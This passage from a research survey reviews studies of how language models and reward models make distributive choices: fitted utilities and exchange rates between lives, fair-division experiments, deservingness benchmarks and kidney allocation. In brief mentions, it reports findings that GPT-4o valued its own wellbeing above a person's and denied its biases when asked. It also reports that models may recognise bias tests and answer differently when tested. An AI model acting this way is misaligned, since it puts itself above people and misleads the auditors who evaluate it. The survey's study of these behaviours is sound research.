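The overall level of alignment depended mainly on the reward model. On a second dataset, PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. The ranking of groups by alignment was more stable from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. Alignment was highest with people from the American South with less formal education.

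A high alignment score can be misleading, however, because a reward model that scores all answers about equally produces a nearly flat distribution, which is never very far from that of a population whose members disagree. Some of the models may well do this. On a separate test that included nonsensical answers, three of the seven chose nonsense about as often as a sensible reply. Elle also gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results describe older and mostly small models.

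Elle then tried describing a person in the prompt or telling the reward model to answer as a member of a group. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. This suggests that developers can't rely on prompts to make a reward model reflect a group's views, such as Norwegians' views on lottery winnings.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Developers use reward models during training, but users interact with the resulting language model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the choices of 23 language models directly. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. Their main set contained 500 outcomes.

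Because the answers varied, they assumed that the utility of each outcome fluctuates around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the mean of x is one unit above that of y and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses x 84 percent of the time. The researchers searched for the means and variances that best matched the observed choices.

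The match was better for larger models. Their choices were also less often circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), and such cycles fell below 1 percent in the largest models. When asked open questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. By the tests in the previous section, these results are good evidence of consistency but not yet of a stable preference.

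The most discussed result concerns human lives. Here each outcome names a number of people, N, from a single country, X, and the researchers fit a curve for each country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The intercept, b, is the utility of saving one person, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The slope, a, measures how much the number of people matters. Because of the logarithm, saving 10 people instead of 1 adds as much utility as saving 100 instead of 10.

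Two groups exchange at the numbers that give them equal utility. If two countries have the same slope, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$$

If their slopes differ, the rate changes with the numbers involved. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued about 10 American lives the same as 1 Japanese life. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They describe such rates as deeply ingrained biases that appear only across many choices and that the model may deny when asked directly.

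The formula can produce a large exchange rate from a mild preference. With a slope of 1, an exchange rate of 10 to 1 requires the intercepts to differ by 2.3. If the variances again add up to 1, the model would then choose the favoured country 99 percent of the time when one life is at stake on each side. With a slope of 0.2, the intercepts need to differ by 0.46 for the same exchange rate, and the model would choose the favoured country only 68 percent of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore mean either that a model strongly favours one country or that it hardly responds to the number of people saved.

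### Forced choices and changing contexts

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the hierarchy of lives came from not allowing a neutral answer. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 of the countries on two scales: a four-point scale that forced it to favor one country, and a five-point scale that added "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

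In partial answer, Mazeika and colleagues argue that an indifferent model forced to choose tends to pick the same letter every time, whichever outcome comes first. Swapping the order of the outcomes turns this into an even split, so indifference alone should not produce a hierarchy, and something else must have skewed GPT-4o's choices. The neutral answers are no more conclusive, because a model that had only learned to say that all lives are equal would give them too.

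It seems more useful to ask which response format resembles the decision a system will face. A scale with a midpoint fits dividing 100 vaccine doses between two towns, because the doses can be split equally. When there is only one ambulance to send, it has to go to one place, so a slight preference could decide every close case.

The other main objection is that the answers depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by translating the questions into seven languages, changing the punctuation and option labels, and inserting the questions into long software-engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. Khan and colleagues got much less stable results with other tasks. When they reversed the order of the answers on an opinion survey, models often changed their answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Ratings of job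 applicants' cover letters also shifted when the prompt cast the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, help to explain the disagreement. They had five models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with the models' answers to a question asked on its own. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed much the same, which fits the strong correlations that Mazeika and colleagues report. The order within categories changed substantially, and exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change GPT-4o's rate of 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1, leaving the direction of the preference the same, but it could reverse a rate of 2 to 1. GPT-4o was not among the five models, so this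 calculation is only a guide to how much its rates might change.

More capable models don't seem to be more stable across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also had the models rank 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic, and compared the rankings for each trait between every pair of contexts. The rankings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, shifted significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons, and those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 15. All five models favoured countries of the Global North more under the bare question than they did on average. Auditors who ask only bare questions would therefore get a skewed sample of each model's behaviour.

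*Utility Engineering* also leaves open whether fitted utilities guide what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting procedure with 136 to 168 outcomes in each domain and argues for a gap between utilities and behaviour. It also checks whether saving more members of the same group receives a higher utility than saving fewer. Any study of exchange rates should include this check, because the slope in the formula has no sensible meaning if utility doesn't rise with the number saved. The paper counts an answer that is neither "A" nor "B" as half a vote for each, so a refusal counts as indifference.

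Even a perfectly stable exchange rate would not show how a model divides something between groups, because each outcome involves only one group. Suppose a model values one person from country Y as much as 10 from country X, and can save 100 people. If the two utilities add up and have equal slopes, the model maximises total utility by saving 50 people from each country, because the intercepts, which produced the 10 to 1 rate, don't affect the split. If the model instead counted each person from Y as 10 people from X, it would save 100 people from Y. The choices that Mazeika and colleagues collected fit both accounts.

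### A test with matched divisions

None of these studies compares an equal division with one based on merit or need. A direct test could use four versions of the supervisor's question that differ only in the facts about the two packers. The table lists Rosa's share first.

| Facts in the prompt | Equality | Merit | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each packed 60 boxes, and neither is short of money | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
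| Rosa packed 80 and Piet 40, and neither is short of money | 60 and 60 | 80 and 40 | 60 and 60 |
| Each packed 60, and Piet needs 90 dollars for rent | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 | 30 and 90 |
| Rosa packed 80 and Piet 40, and Piet needs 90 dollars for rent | 60 and 60 | 80 and 40 | 30 and 90 |

The auditor would score the same three divisions under every prompt, using the same sentence for each and changing only the amounts. Reward models often favour longer answers, so an explanation attached to one division could decide the result. She could test the effect of wording separately by adding "this is the fair split" to each division in turn.

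She would also need to allow for the possibility that a reward model just likes the look of "60 and 60". The first prompt provides the baseline. The effect of merit is the gap between the merit split and the equal split when Rosa packed more, minus the same gap when both packed 60:

$$M = [r(80,40)-r(60,60)]_{\text{Rosa packed more}} - [r(80,40)-r(60,60)]_{\text{both packed 60}}$$

Suppose the gap is −0.1 when Rosa packed more and −0.9 when she didn't. The equal split scores higher both times, so either comparison alone would make the reward model look egalitarian. But the merit effect is 0.8, so Rosa's extra work considerably raises the merit split's score relative to the equal split's. The third prompt gives the effect of need in the same way, and the fourth shows which principle has more influence on the scores when merit and need conflict.

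Small changes to the scenario would cover the other distinctions that matter to people. Giving one worker a jammed tape dispenser would separate effort from output. To measure how much weight the reward model gives equality, the auditor can shrink the equal split until it scores the same as the merit split. If 50 dollars each ties with 80 and 40, equality makes up for a total that is 20 dollars smaller. Swapping the names and their order would catch the kind of bias that Kumar and colleagues found. The auditor should also test reward models trained from several original models, each combined with several sets of human comparisons, since both can influence the scores.

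Real people would then have to judge the same pairs. A gap of −0.1 predicts that 47.5 percent of raters prefer the merit split, and the auditor could check this against the actual percentage in Norway, the United States or China. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B to match a citizens' assembly simulated by another language model, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, but this does not measure agreement with real people.

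The four prompts would also work on a language model, with a few additions. The menu should include "no preference", and each outcome should state what both Rosa and Piet receive. The auditor should also place the question inside several realistic tasks, such as drafting a payroll memo or replying to a worker's complaint, to see whether the model chooses the same division in all of them.

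## Experiments in which a model divides goods between others

The audits in the previous section compared scores and choices between fixed outcomes. Researchers have also asked language models to divide a set of goods fairly between other people. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) calls a model in this position a third-party planner. The planner has no share of its own to judge, so it gains nothing from any division. In the two main studies, the people receiving the goods differ only in how much they value each item, so merit and need play no part. The studies compare equitability, envy-freeness, maximin and efficiency.

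### Why equitable divisions are hard to find

In the earlier example, one person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Hosseini and Khanna designed this example so that each criterion selects a different division.

Each item can go to either person or to nobody, which makes 27 possible divisions. The efficient division gives each item to whoever values it more, so the planner can find it with three comparisons. Finding the equitable division, in which each person's share is worth 35, requires searching through combinations of items. It gives item 1 to the second person, although the first values it more, and item 3 to the first person. Item 2 is thrown away, although it is the one the second person values most. No other division gives the two people equal value, apart from throwing everything away. A planner that works through the items one at a time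 will therefore tend towards efficiency, even if it would choose equality after comparing all the divisions.

### Ten problems from a human experiment

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from Herreiner and Puppe's 2007 questionnaire study. They gave each problem 100 times to four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 70B. In the prompt, they listed what each item was worth to each person and explained that the planner could throw items away but not split them. They then asked for the division the model considered fairest and said there were no correct answers.

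Problem 6 has four items and three people, who value the items as follows.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Second person | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Third person | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

Four divisions account for most of the human answers, and each model's most common answer is also among them.

| Value of each person's share | Criteria it meets | People who chose it | Models that gave it most often |
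|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | Equitability | 32.6% | None |
| 48, 60, 52 | Envy-freeness, maximin | 28.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
| 48, 40, 52 | Envy-freeness | 18.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| 48, 20, 97 | Efficiency | 7.9% | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

GPT-4o proposed the equitable division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

The models didn't obviously do worse than the human participants here. The equitable division gives nobody their favourite item and leaves all three people worse off than the second division does. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many think it is a mistake. More than a quarter of the human participants gave the same answer as GPT-4o and Claude usually did. Llama's usual answer is harder to defend. It gives each item to whoever values it most, which raises the total by 5 compared with the second division but leaves the second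 person 40 worse off.

Across all ten problems, 31 percent of people's answers were equitable, compared with 6.5 to 8.5 percent of each model's. The models chose the division with the largest total more often than people did (17 to 36 percent of answers, against 12 percent). They differed a good deal from one another on the other criteria. Claude gave envy-free divisions more often than people did (51 percent against 44). GPT-4o gave maximin divisions about as often as people did (33 percent against 34), while Gemini and Llama gave them less than half as often.

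These averages don't show how much people's choices depended on the problem. The table compares the perfectly equitable division with the most popular alternative in each of five problems.

| Problem | Equitable division | People who chose it | Most popular alternative | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31, 31, 31 | 16.5% | 32, 33, 32 | 64.4% |
| 5 | 45, 45, 45 | 9.3% | 52, 48, 51 | 50.0% |
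| 2 | 45, 45, 45 | 26.2% | 47, 48, 43 | 26.2% |
| 6 | 45, 45, 45 | 32.6% | 48, 60, 52 | 28.1% |
| 7 (includes money) | 45, 45, 45 | 55.1% | 45, 40, 50 | 12.7% |

In problems 4 and 5, a slightly unequal division makes everyone better off, and most people accept such a division. In problem 6, the gains come with a gap of 12 between the best-off and worst-off person, and about a third of people give up the gains to avoid the gap. In problem 7, an equal division wastes nothing, and a majority choose it. So people seem to weigh equality against the gains it would give up, rather than follow it as a rule. The figure for problem 5 may be low for another reason, though, since six items and three people allow 4,096 possible divisions and some people may not have found the equitable one.

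Hosseini and Khanna also rewrote problem 2 to widen the gaps. The equitable division now gave each person 50, but Claude proposed shares worth 60, 75 and 35 in 86 percent of its answers, and Llama proposed 60, 125 and 20 in 66 percent. GPT-4o chose the equitable division more often than the other models did, in 10 percent of its answers.

### Using money to even things out

A planner who can't split items can use money to even out the value of people's shares. Problem 7 has three items and 5 units of money, and each unit of money is worth one unit of value to everyone. If the first person gets item 1, the second item 2 and the third item 3, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. Fifty-five percent of people found this answer, while GPT-4o gave it 8 percent of the time, Gemini 2 percent, and Claude and Llama never.

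The researchers then wrote simpler problems with two people, two items and 50 units of money. In one, both people value the first item at 60 and the second at 40. Whoever gets the better item should receive 15 units and the other person 35, so that both end up with 75. Every model except GPT-4o instead divided the money equally, which leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65. These models applied equality to the money rather than to what each person ended up with. GPT-4o often found the right answer in these two-person problems, though it rarely did in problem 7.

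### Choosing from a menu

Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude, behaved very differently when they chose a division from a list instead of producing one. Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five divisions for each of five problems, mostly the ones people had proposed most often, and asked for the fairest. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equitable division more than 60 percent of the time in every problem, and Claude chose it more than 70 percent of the time in every problem except the one with money. In problem 6, both models chose it more than 80 percent of the time, although GPT-4o had produced it only once in 100 attempts.

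Gemini and Llama did not change in this way. They chose the equitable division in less than 2 percent of their answers, and Gemini most often chose the largest total in every problem. Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Fairness Behind the Veil*, found a similar difference among open models choosing between societies without knowing their own place in them. Phi4 leaned towards equality, while gemma3 favoured utilitarian or riskier outcomes.

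Hosseini and Khanna conclude that the menu brings GPT-4o closer to human values on equality, but their own figures suggest that it makes GPT-4o favor equality more than people do. In problem 5, GPT-4o and Claude chose the equitable division more than 80 percent of the time. Among people whose answer was one of the four on the menu, only about 12 percent chose it, and in problem 6, 37 percent did. These people proposed their own divisions, however, and a fair comparison would need people who chose from the same menu.

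A second menu tested whether the two models care about the size of a gap or only prefer identical numbers. It offered five unequal divisions for problem 2, with gaps from 20 to 72. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap 89 percent of the time and Claude 73 percent. Another option was the same division, except that the first person also received a leftover item worth 3 to her. This would have left nobody worse off but widened the gap from 20 to 23. GPT-4o chose it only 11 percent of the time, so it usually preferred to discard the item. Gemini chose the largest gap 93 percent of the time, but this may not show a preference for inequality, because that option also had by far the largest total.

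### A different preference or a failed search

GPT-4o and Claude may have favoured equality all along but failed to find allocations that achieved it, or the menu may have produced a preference that they don't show elsewhere.

Much of the evidence suggests that the models fail to find equitable divisions when they search for them. Hosseini and Khanna also told the models to find the division in which everyone values their own share equally. Even in the example with only 27 possible divisions, GPT-4o succeeded 16 percent of the time, Claude 12 percent, and Gemini and Llama 1 percent each. When told to maximise the total, the four models succeeded between 88 and 100 percent of the time. We can't tell whether a model prefers equitable divisions if it can't produce one on request. The models' explanations suggest why they failed. They describe giving items one by one to people who value them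 highly, and they often contain mistaken comparisons. When given a menu, the models didn't have to search for a division, but they still had to add up what each share was worth in a handful of divisions.

However, failure to find the equitable division doesn't explain all the results. Gemini and Llama rejected that division even when it was on the menu. When the researchers showed the models a worked example before asking for a division, the results also differed between two otherwise similar problems. In problem 2, Claude gave the equitable division 44 percent of the time and GPT-4o 28 percent. In problem 6, Claude never gave it and GPT-4o gave it 3 percent of the time. Equality satisfies maximin in problem 2 but not in problem 6, where Claude nearly always gave one of the two envy-free divisions in the table above. Perhaps the models were looking for the division that was best for the worst-off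 person and found the equal division only when the two coincided. If so, the menu did change their priorities, because in problem 6 it included a better division for the worst-off person and they still chose 45 for everyone.

GPT-4o and Claude probably produced so few equitable divisions because they had trouble finding them, but the high rates when models chose from a menu probably don't measure a settled preference either. Small changes in format also affected the models' answers. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the division in a fixed data format without first letting the model answer freely, GPT-4o's most common answer changed in three of the ten problems and Claude's changed in seven. With the fixed format, Gemini gave the same division for problem 5 in 99 of 100 attempts, but only 7 times after the researchers listed the items in a different order. By the standards set out earlier,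 these models fail the format test.

The purpose stated in the prompt also affected how the models divided goods. The researchers tested this on three problems without money. When asked for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one, every model most often maximised the total. A user who wants a fair division from one of these models therefore has to ask for it.

Hosseini and Khanna also came close to the test for norms described earlier, which changes what a system believes about other people. They added to the menu the percentage of people who had chosen each division. The most common choice of Claude, Gemini and Llama changed in problems 2 and 6, and GPT-4o chose equality significantly less often in problem 5, where few people had chosen it. Someone following a norm might respond this way, but so might a model that took the percentages as a hint about the expected answer.

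### Fairness in larger problems

Ten hand-made problems can't show how often equality and efficiency conflict in general. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) used randomly generated problems, with 2 to 10 people and up to five items per person, and 4,835 real problems from Spliddit.org, a website on which people divide goods. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the items "fairly", without defining the word, and told them to answer without giving any reasoning.

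The researchers mainly measured fairness by envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1. A division meets this standard if nobody would envy another person once a single item is removed from that person's share. Full envy-freeness is sometimes impossible with items that can't be split, but an EF1 division always exists. For divisions that fall short, they calculated a score between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \min_{i \neq j}\ \max_{g \in A_j}\ \frac{v_i(A_i)}{v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\})}$$

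Here A is a person's share, v is what person i thinks a share is worth, and scores above 1 count as 1. Suppose Rosa values her own share at 30 and the three items in Piet's share at 40, 25 and 15. Without the item worth 40, Piet's share is worth 40 to her, so this pair scores 30/40, or 0.75. The whole division gets the score of its worst pair, so one person who receives nothing can bring the score down to zero, however well everyone else does.

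The models scored poorly on fairness and well on efficiency. GPT-4o averaged 35 percent on EF1, Claude 36 percent and Gemini 17 percent, while all three reached 92 to 94 percent of the largest possible total. For comparison, the researchers ran the algorithm that Spliddit uses, which maximises the product of the values of everyone's shares. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so the algorithm avoids leaving people out whenever it can. It scored 100 percent on EF1 and reached 86 percent of the largest total, 6 to 8 points below the models.

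The difference was largest when some people assigned higher values than others. With 15 items, one person's values might add up to 450 and another's to 1,050. A planner who wants the largest total then gives nearly everything to the second person. As the researchers widened this range, the models' fairness scores fell quickly while their totals stayed high. Favoring the person with higher values may be reasonable if the numbers measure real benefit, since that person gains more from each item. But if they only measure how strongly people state their wishes, the planner rewards exaggeration. Spliddit avoids this problem by giving every user 1,000 points to spread across the items. The models did better on fairness there, even compared with random problems in which everyone's values also had the same total.

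The kind of goods made almost no difference. The models divided heirlooms among siblings after a parent's death in much the same way as they divided machines among corporate teams. But Cookson and colleagues described each situation only briefly, and they suggest that more detail, such as a history of rivalry between the siblings, might change the results. The models were much more likely to give everyone the same number of items when there was exactly one item per person, even when this somewhat reduced the total.

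### Steering a model towards a criterion

Cookson and colleagues tried two other prompts. In one, they defined EF1 mathematically and told the model to find a fair division that satisfied it. In the other, they posed the same problem as a puzzle about sets of numbers, without mentioning fairness or goods.

The first prompt made divisions fairer, but scores still fell as people's total values diverged. With the puzzle, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini held steady, but Claude still favoured the total. The researchers conclude that the best way to make a model follow a criterion is to state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fair", because otherwise the model mixes the criterion with its own notions of fairness. The results support this advice for two of the three models.

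This result also helps show whether the models prefer less fair divisions or fail to find fairer ones. The puzzle and the fairness prompt require the same calculation, so GPT-4o and Gemini could find fairer divisions than the ones they gave when asked for fairness. They may associate fair allocation with giving things to those who value them most, or the puzzle may have prompted a better method, such as letting people take turns to pick, which always satisfies EF1. Limited ability also affected the results, since scores fell under every prompt as the number of people grew.

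An earlier draft of the study, *Don’t Try This at Home*, gives another reason to doubt that every unequal division reflects a preference for efficiency. In that draft, the researchers drew each person's value for each item independently from 0 to 10. Gemini scored lower on EF1 than an algorithm that ignores fairness and maximises the total, and Gemini's totals were also poor. A planner that preferred efficiency would have done better on at least one of the two. Naming a criterion in the prompt had only small effects in the draft, which did not yet include the puzzle version.

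A developer who can state the criterion mathematically may not need a language model to divide the goods, because a standard algorithm can do it more reliably. Cookson and colleagues suggest combining the two. The language model would use the descriptions to detect, for instance, that two items are substitutes or that someone has probably entered a value by mistake, and the algorithm would then calculate the division.

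The two main studies tested models from 2024. The draft left out OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, because they cost too much to run. Hosseini and Khanna's original test would be more informative with such models, because a model that can check all 256 divisions in problem 6 will find the equitable one, which gives everyone 45. If the model then proposed that division, a failure to find it would better explain GPT-4o's results. If the model proposed 48, 60 and 52 but still chose 45 for everyone from a menu, the menu would have to be changing its choice.

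## Experiments in which claimants differ in need, merit or blame

In the experiments so far, the people receiving goods differed only in how much they valued each item. Real claimants also differ in how badly off they are, what they have contributed and whether they caused their own trouble. A tenant might need 90 dollars for rent because he broke his arm or because he gambled away his wages. His need is the same in both cases, but many people would help him more readily after the broken arm. Blame is roughly the reverse of merit, since it lowers a person's share for bad choices.

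### Five criteria for deserving help

The sociologists Wim van Oorschot and Femke Roosma used surveys from several countries to identify five criteria, known by their initials as CARIN, by which Western publics judge people who claim welfare. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is a test of language models based on these criteria.

| Criterion | What people want to know about a claimant | How the test handles it |
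|---|---|---|
| Control | Did they bring the hardship on themselves? | Five accounts of the cause |
| Attitude | Are they grateful? | The same kind of closing in every appeal |
| Reciprocity | Have they contributed or helped others? | Left implicit |
| Identity | Do they belong to the same group as the judge? | Names that suggest race and gender |
| Need | How severe is the hardship? | Medical, rent and education appeals, never compared in one prompt |

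Reciprocity is the criterion closest to merit, but the test doesn't vary it. The control criterion distinguishes choice from luck, as meritocrats do when they divide earnings.

Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, covering 15 situations with five versions of each, and checked their length and content against 1.3 million campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Combining them with four racial groups and two genders gave 600 appeals. In all five versions of one situation, a tenant without a car has lost most of her shifts and is two months behind on her rent. One version doesn't explain why she has no car. In the others, she had an accident (an external cause), put off checking a faulty engine (self-caused), crashed while driving drunk (stigmatised), or crashed while driving drunk and has since started counselling (stigmatised with reform).

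Lukk gave three tasks to fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and none refused. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in a group. Lukk asked for numbers only and switched off or limited the models' reasoning where possible.

### What blame costs a claimant

Every model gave less money to claimants who were more to blame. Five claimants shared the money in each comparison, so an equal share was 2,000 dollars. On average, claimants whose need had an external cause received 469 dollars more than those who had caused their own need, who in turn received 691 dollars more than stigmatised claimants. The gap between the first and last groups was therefore 1,160 dollars, more than half an equal share, although their needs were the same. Stigmatised claimants who said they were reforming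 received 795 dollars more than those who did not.

Grok 4.20 added 3,508 dollars for reform, which raised the average considerably. The average for the other 13 models is about 590 dollars. Rankings are less affected by an outlier, and in them reform moved a stigmatised claimant up 1.31 places, slightly more than the 1.09 places between self-caused and stigmatised need. A drinker in treatment therefore ranked a little above someone who had made an ordinary bad choice.

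The amounts also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one set of comparisons, the median model gave 165 dollars more for need with an external cause than for self-caused need. The gap rose to 280 dollars with a prompt about who would benefit most and to 381 dollars with one about who most deserved support. The reward for reform rose from 100 dollars to 433 and 467 dollars with the same two prompts. The order of the causes is therefore a more reliable finding than the amounts.

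The models may have been responding to the claimant's prospects as well as to blame, and the appeals can't separate the two because they change both. A tenant in counselling may be more likely to keep her job and her flat than one who is still drinking, so a donor who cared only about results might also give her more. Lukk treats "who would benefit most" as a question about need, but it is closer to efficiency.

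Lukk also had no matched human sample and compared the models with patterns from survey research, so we don't know how people would have divided money among these claimants. The test's score for agreement with human views of deservingness ranges from 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 1.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score keeps rising as the gaps between claimants grow, so a model that punished blame much more harshly than people do would score very well. Lukk doubts that models should copy human judgments of deservingness at all.

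### Equal splits when only the names differ

Lukk also tested whether models ignore race and gender. In open comparisons, all the claimants told the same story under different names. In disguised comparisons, each claimant told a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that each racial and gender group told each story equally often. Lukk chose names whose imagined owners people had rated as about equally competent and hardworking.

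When claimants in an open comparison differed only in race or gender, the median model split the money equally every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting it equally in about a third of the comparisons that varied race. In disguised comparisons, the median rate of equal splits fell to 2 percent for race and 28 percent for gender.

That fall isn't in itself evidence of bias, since an unbiased judge would also give different amounts to people with different stories. The average gap between groups is better evidence, and it rose from 36 to 121 dollars for race and from 25 to 102 for gender. The larger figures are only about 5 and 2 percent of an equal share, and part of the rise may be chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group the model favoured, so random variation always raises the average, and a model that splits everything equally has no such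 variation.

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits:

- The models may detect that someone is testing them for bias and give the socially desirable answer.
- They may have learned to split equally when a prompt resembles the bias tests in their training data, without detecting its purpose.
- They may simply be right, because a name is no reason to give anyone more money.

Lukk objects to the last explanation on the grounds that the principle shouldn't depend on how obvious the comparison is. But a judge can sincerely hold a principle and still apply it badly in a complicated case. When open comparisons varied only the cause of the hardship, the models split equally just 3 percent of the time, so they weren't splitting equally whenever the appeals looked alike. This fits all three explanations, since the cause of a hardship is both a less common subject of bias tests and a more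 plausible reason to treat people differently. Lukk suggests that settling the question would require a model whose whole training process is public.

The direction of the remaining bias changed with the task. Models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants 0.05 to 0.09 points above white claimants on the five-point scale. In rankings, Asian claimants fell 0.07 places behind white claimants, and Black claimants were level with white claimants. Some models broke the ranking rules by giving tied ranks, in 6.8 percent of open race comparisons and almost never in disguised ones. Earlier audits of hiring and pay disagreed about whether models favour or penalise minorities, and Lukk argues that differences in format can produce such contradictions. By the tests set out earlier, the effect of cause is consistent across formats, unlike the effect of names.

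### Turning human choices into kidney priorities

Researchers were using public judgments to allocate kidneys before language models could make such choices. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two or more of these pairs can swap donors, and an algorithm picks the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several combinations often tie, so the exchange needs a way to choose between them.

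In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked 100 members of the public which features a kidney allocation policy ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. Eighty said it should consider age, though the instructions had used age as an example. Fifty-three named behaviour that affects health, and 44 named general health. Another 289 people then chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

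Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. In this model, a patient's chance of being chosen over another is her score divided by the sum of their two scores. The healthy young light drinker received a score of 1, an otherwise identical patient with cancer 0.236, and the old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003. The score of 0.236 means that about 81 percent of people would give the kidney to the healthy patient over the otherwise identical one with cancer. The researchers point out that it doesn't mean people think saving the healthy patient is four times as important. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to choose between saving two people and saving three.

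For these reasons, the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. It then solves

$$\max_{M} \sum_{v \in M} w_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M| \geq Q$$

where M is a feasible set of patients to receive kidneys and w is each patient's score. No patient loses a kidney to someone with a higher score if that would reduce the number of transplants.

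Tie-breaking still had large effects. In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm found kidneys for about 62 percent of each type of patient. The new algorithm matched about the same number overall, but it matched patients with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. So if two patients compete for one place, a 51 percent majority settles the tie as firmly as an 81 percent majority. Training a language model to maximise a reward removes disagreement in much the same way.

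### How language models rank patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same choices and two related sets. The models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed with people less often about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people preferred those with more. Across 14 choices, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority, while each model departed from its own more common answer between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time.

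Models and people differed more over the eight patients from the kidney-exchange study. People generally put age before drinking, but other facts could outweigh a patient's youth. In the original survey, the healthy 70-year-old light drinker won 56 percent of his comparisons, and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 44 percent. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Such a rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. These models considered relevant facts but didn't weigh them against each other as people did.

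Models and people disagreed most in cases that divide people. When one patient was better on every count, more than 90 percent of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. When each patient was better on some counts, most models often chose against the human majority. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

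Models also rarely chose options that expressed indecision. When Dickerson and colleagues added an option to flip a coin, people used it in most of the scenarios, but the models seldom did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

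*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used real records from the American transplant system. It gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro 20 kidneys, each with 15 compatible candidates, and asked them either to choose one candidate or to rank all 15. For one kidney, all three models ranked the two candidates with blood type AB last. Those candidates can accept a kidney of any blood type, so they had better chances of finding another. The researchers suggest that the models ranked them last for this reason. If so, the models were responding to need.

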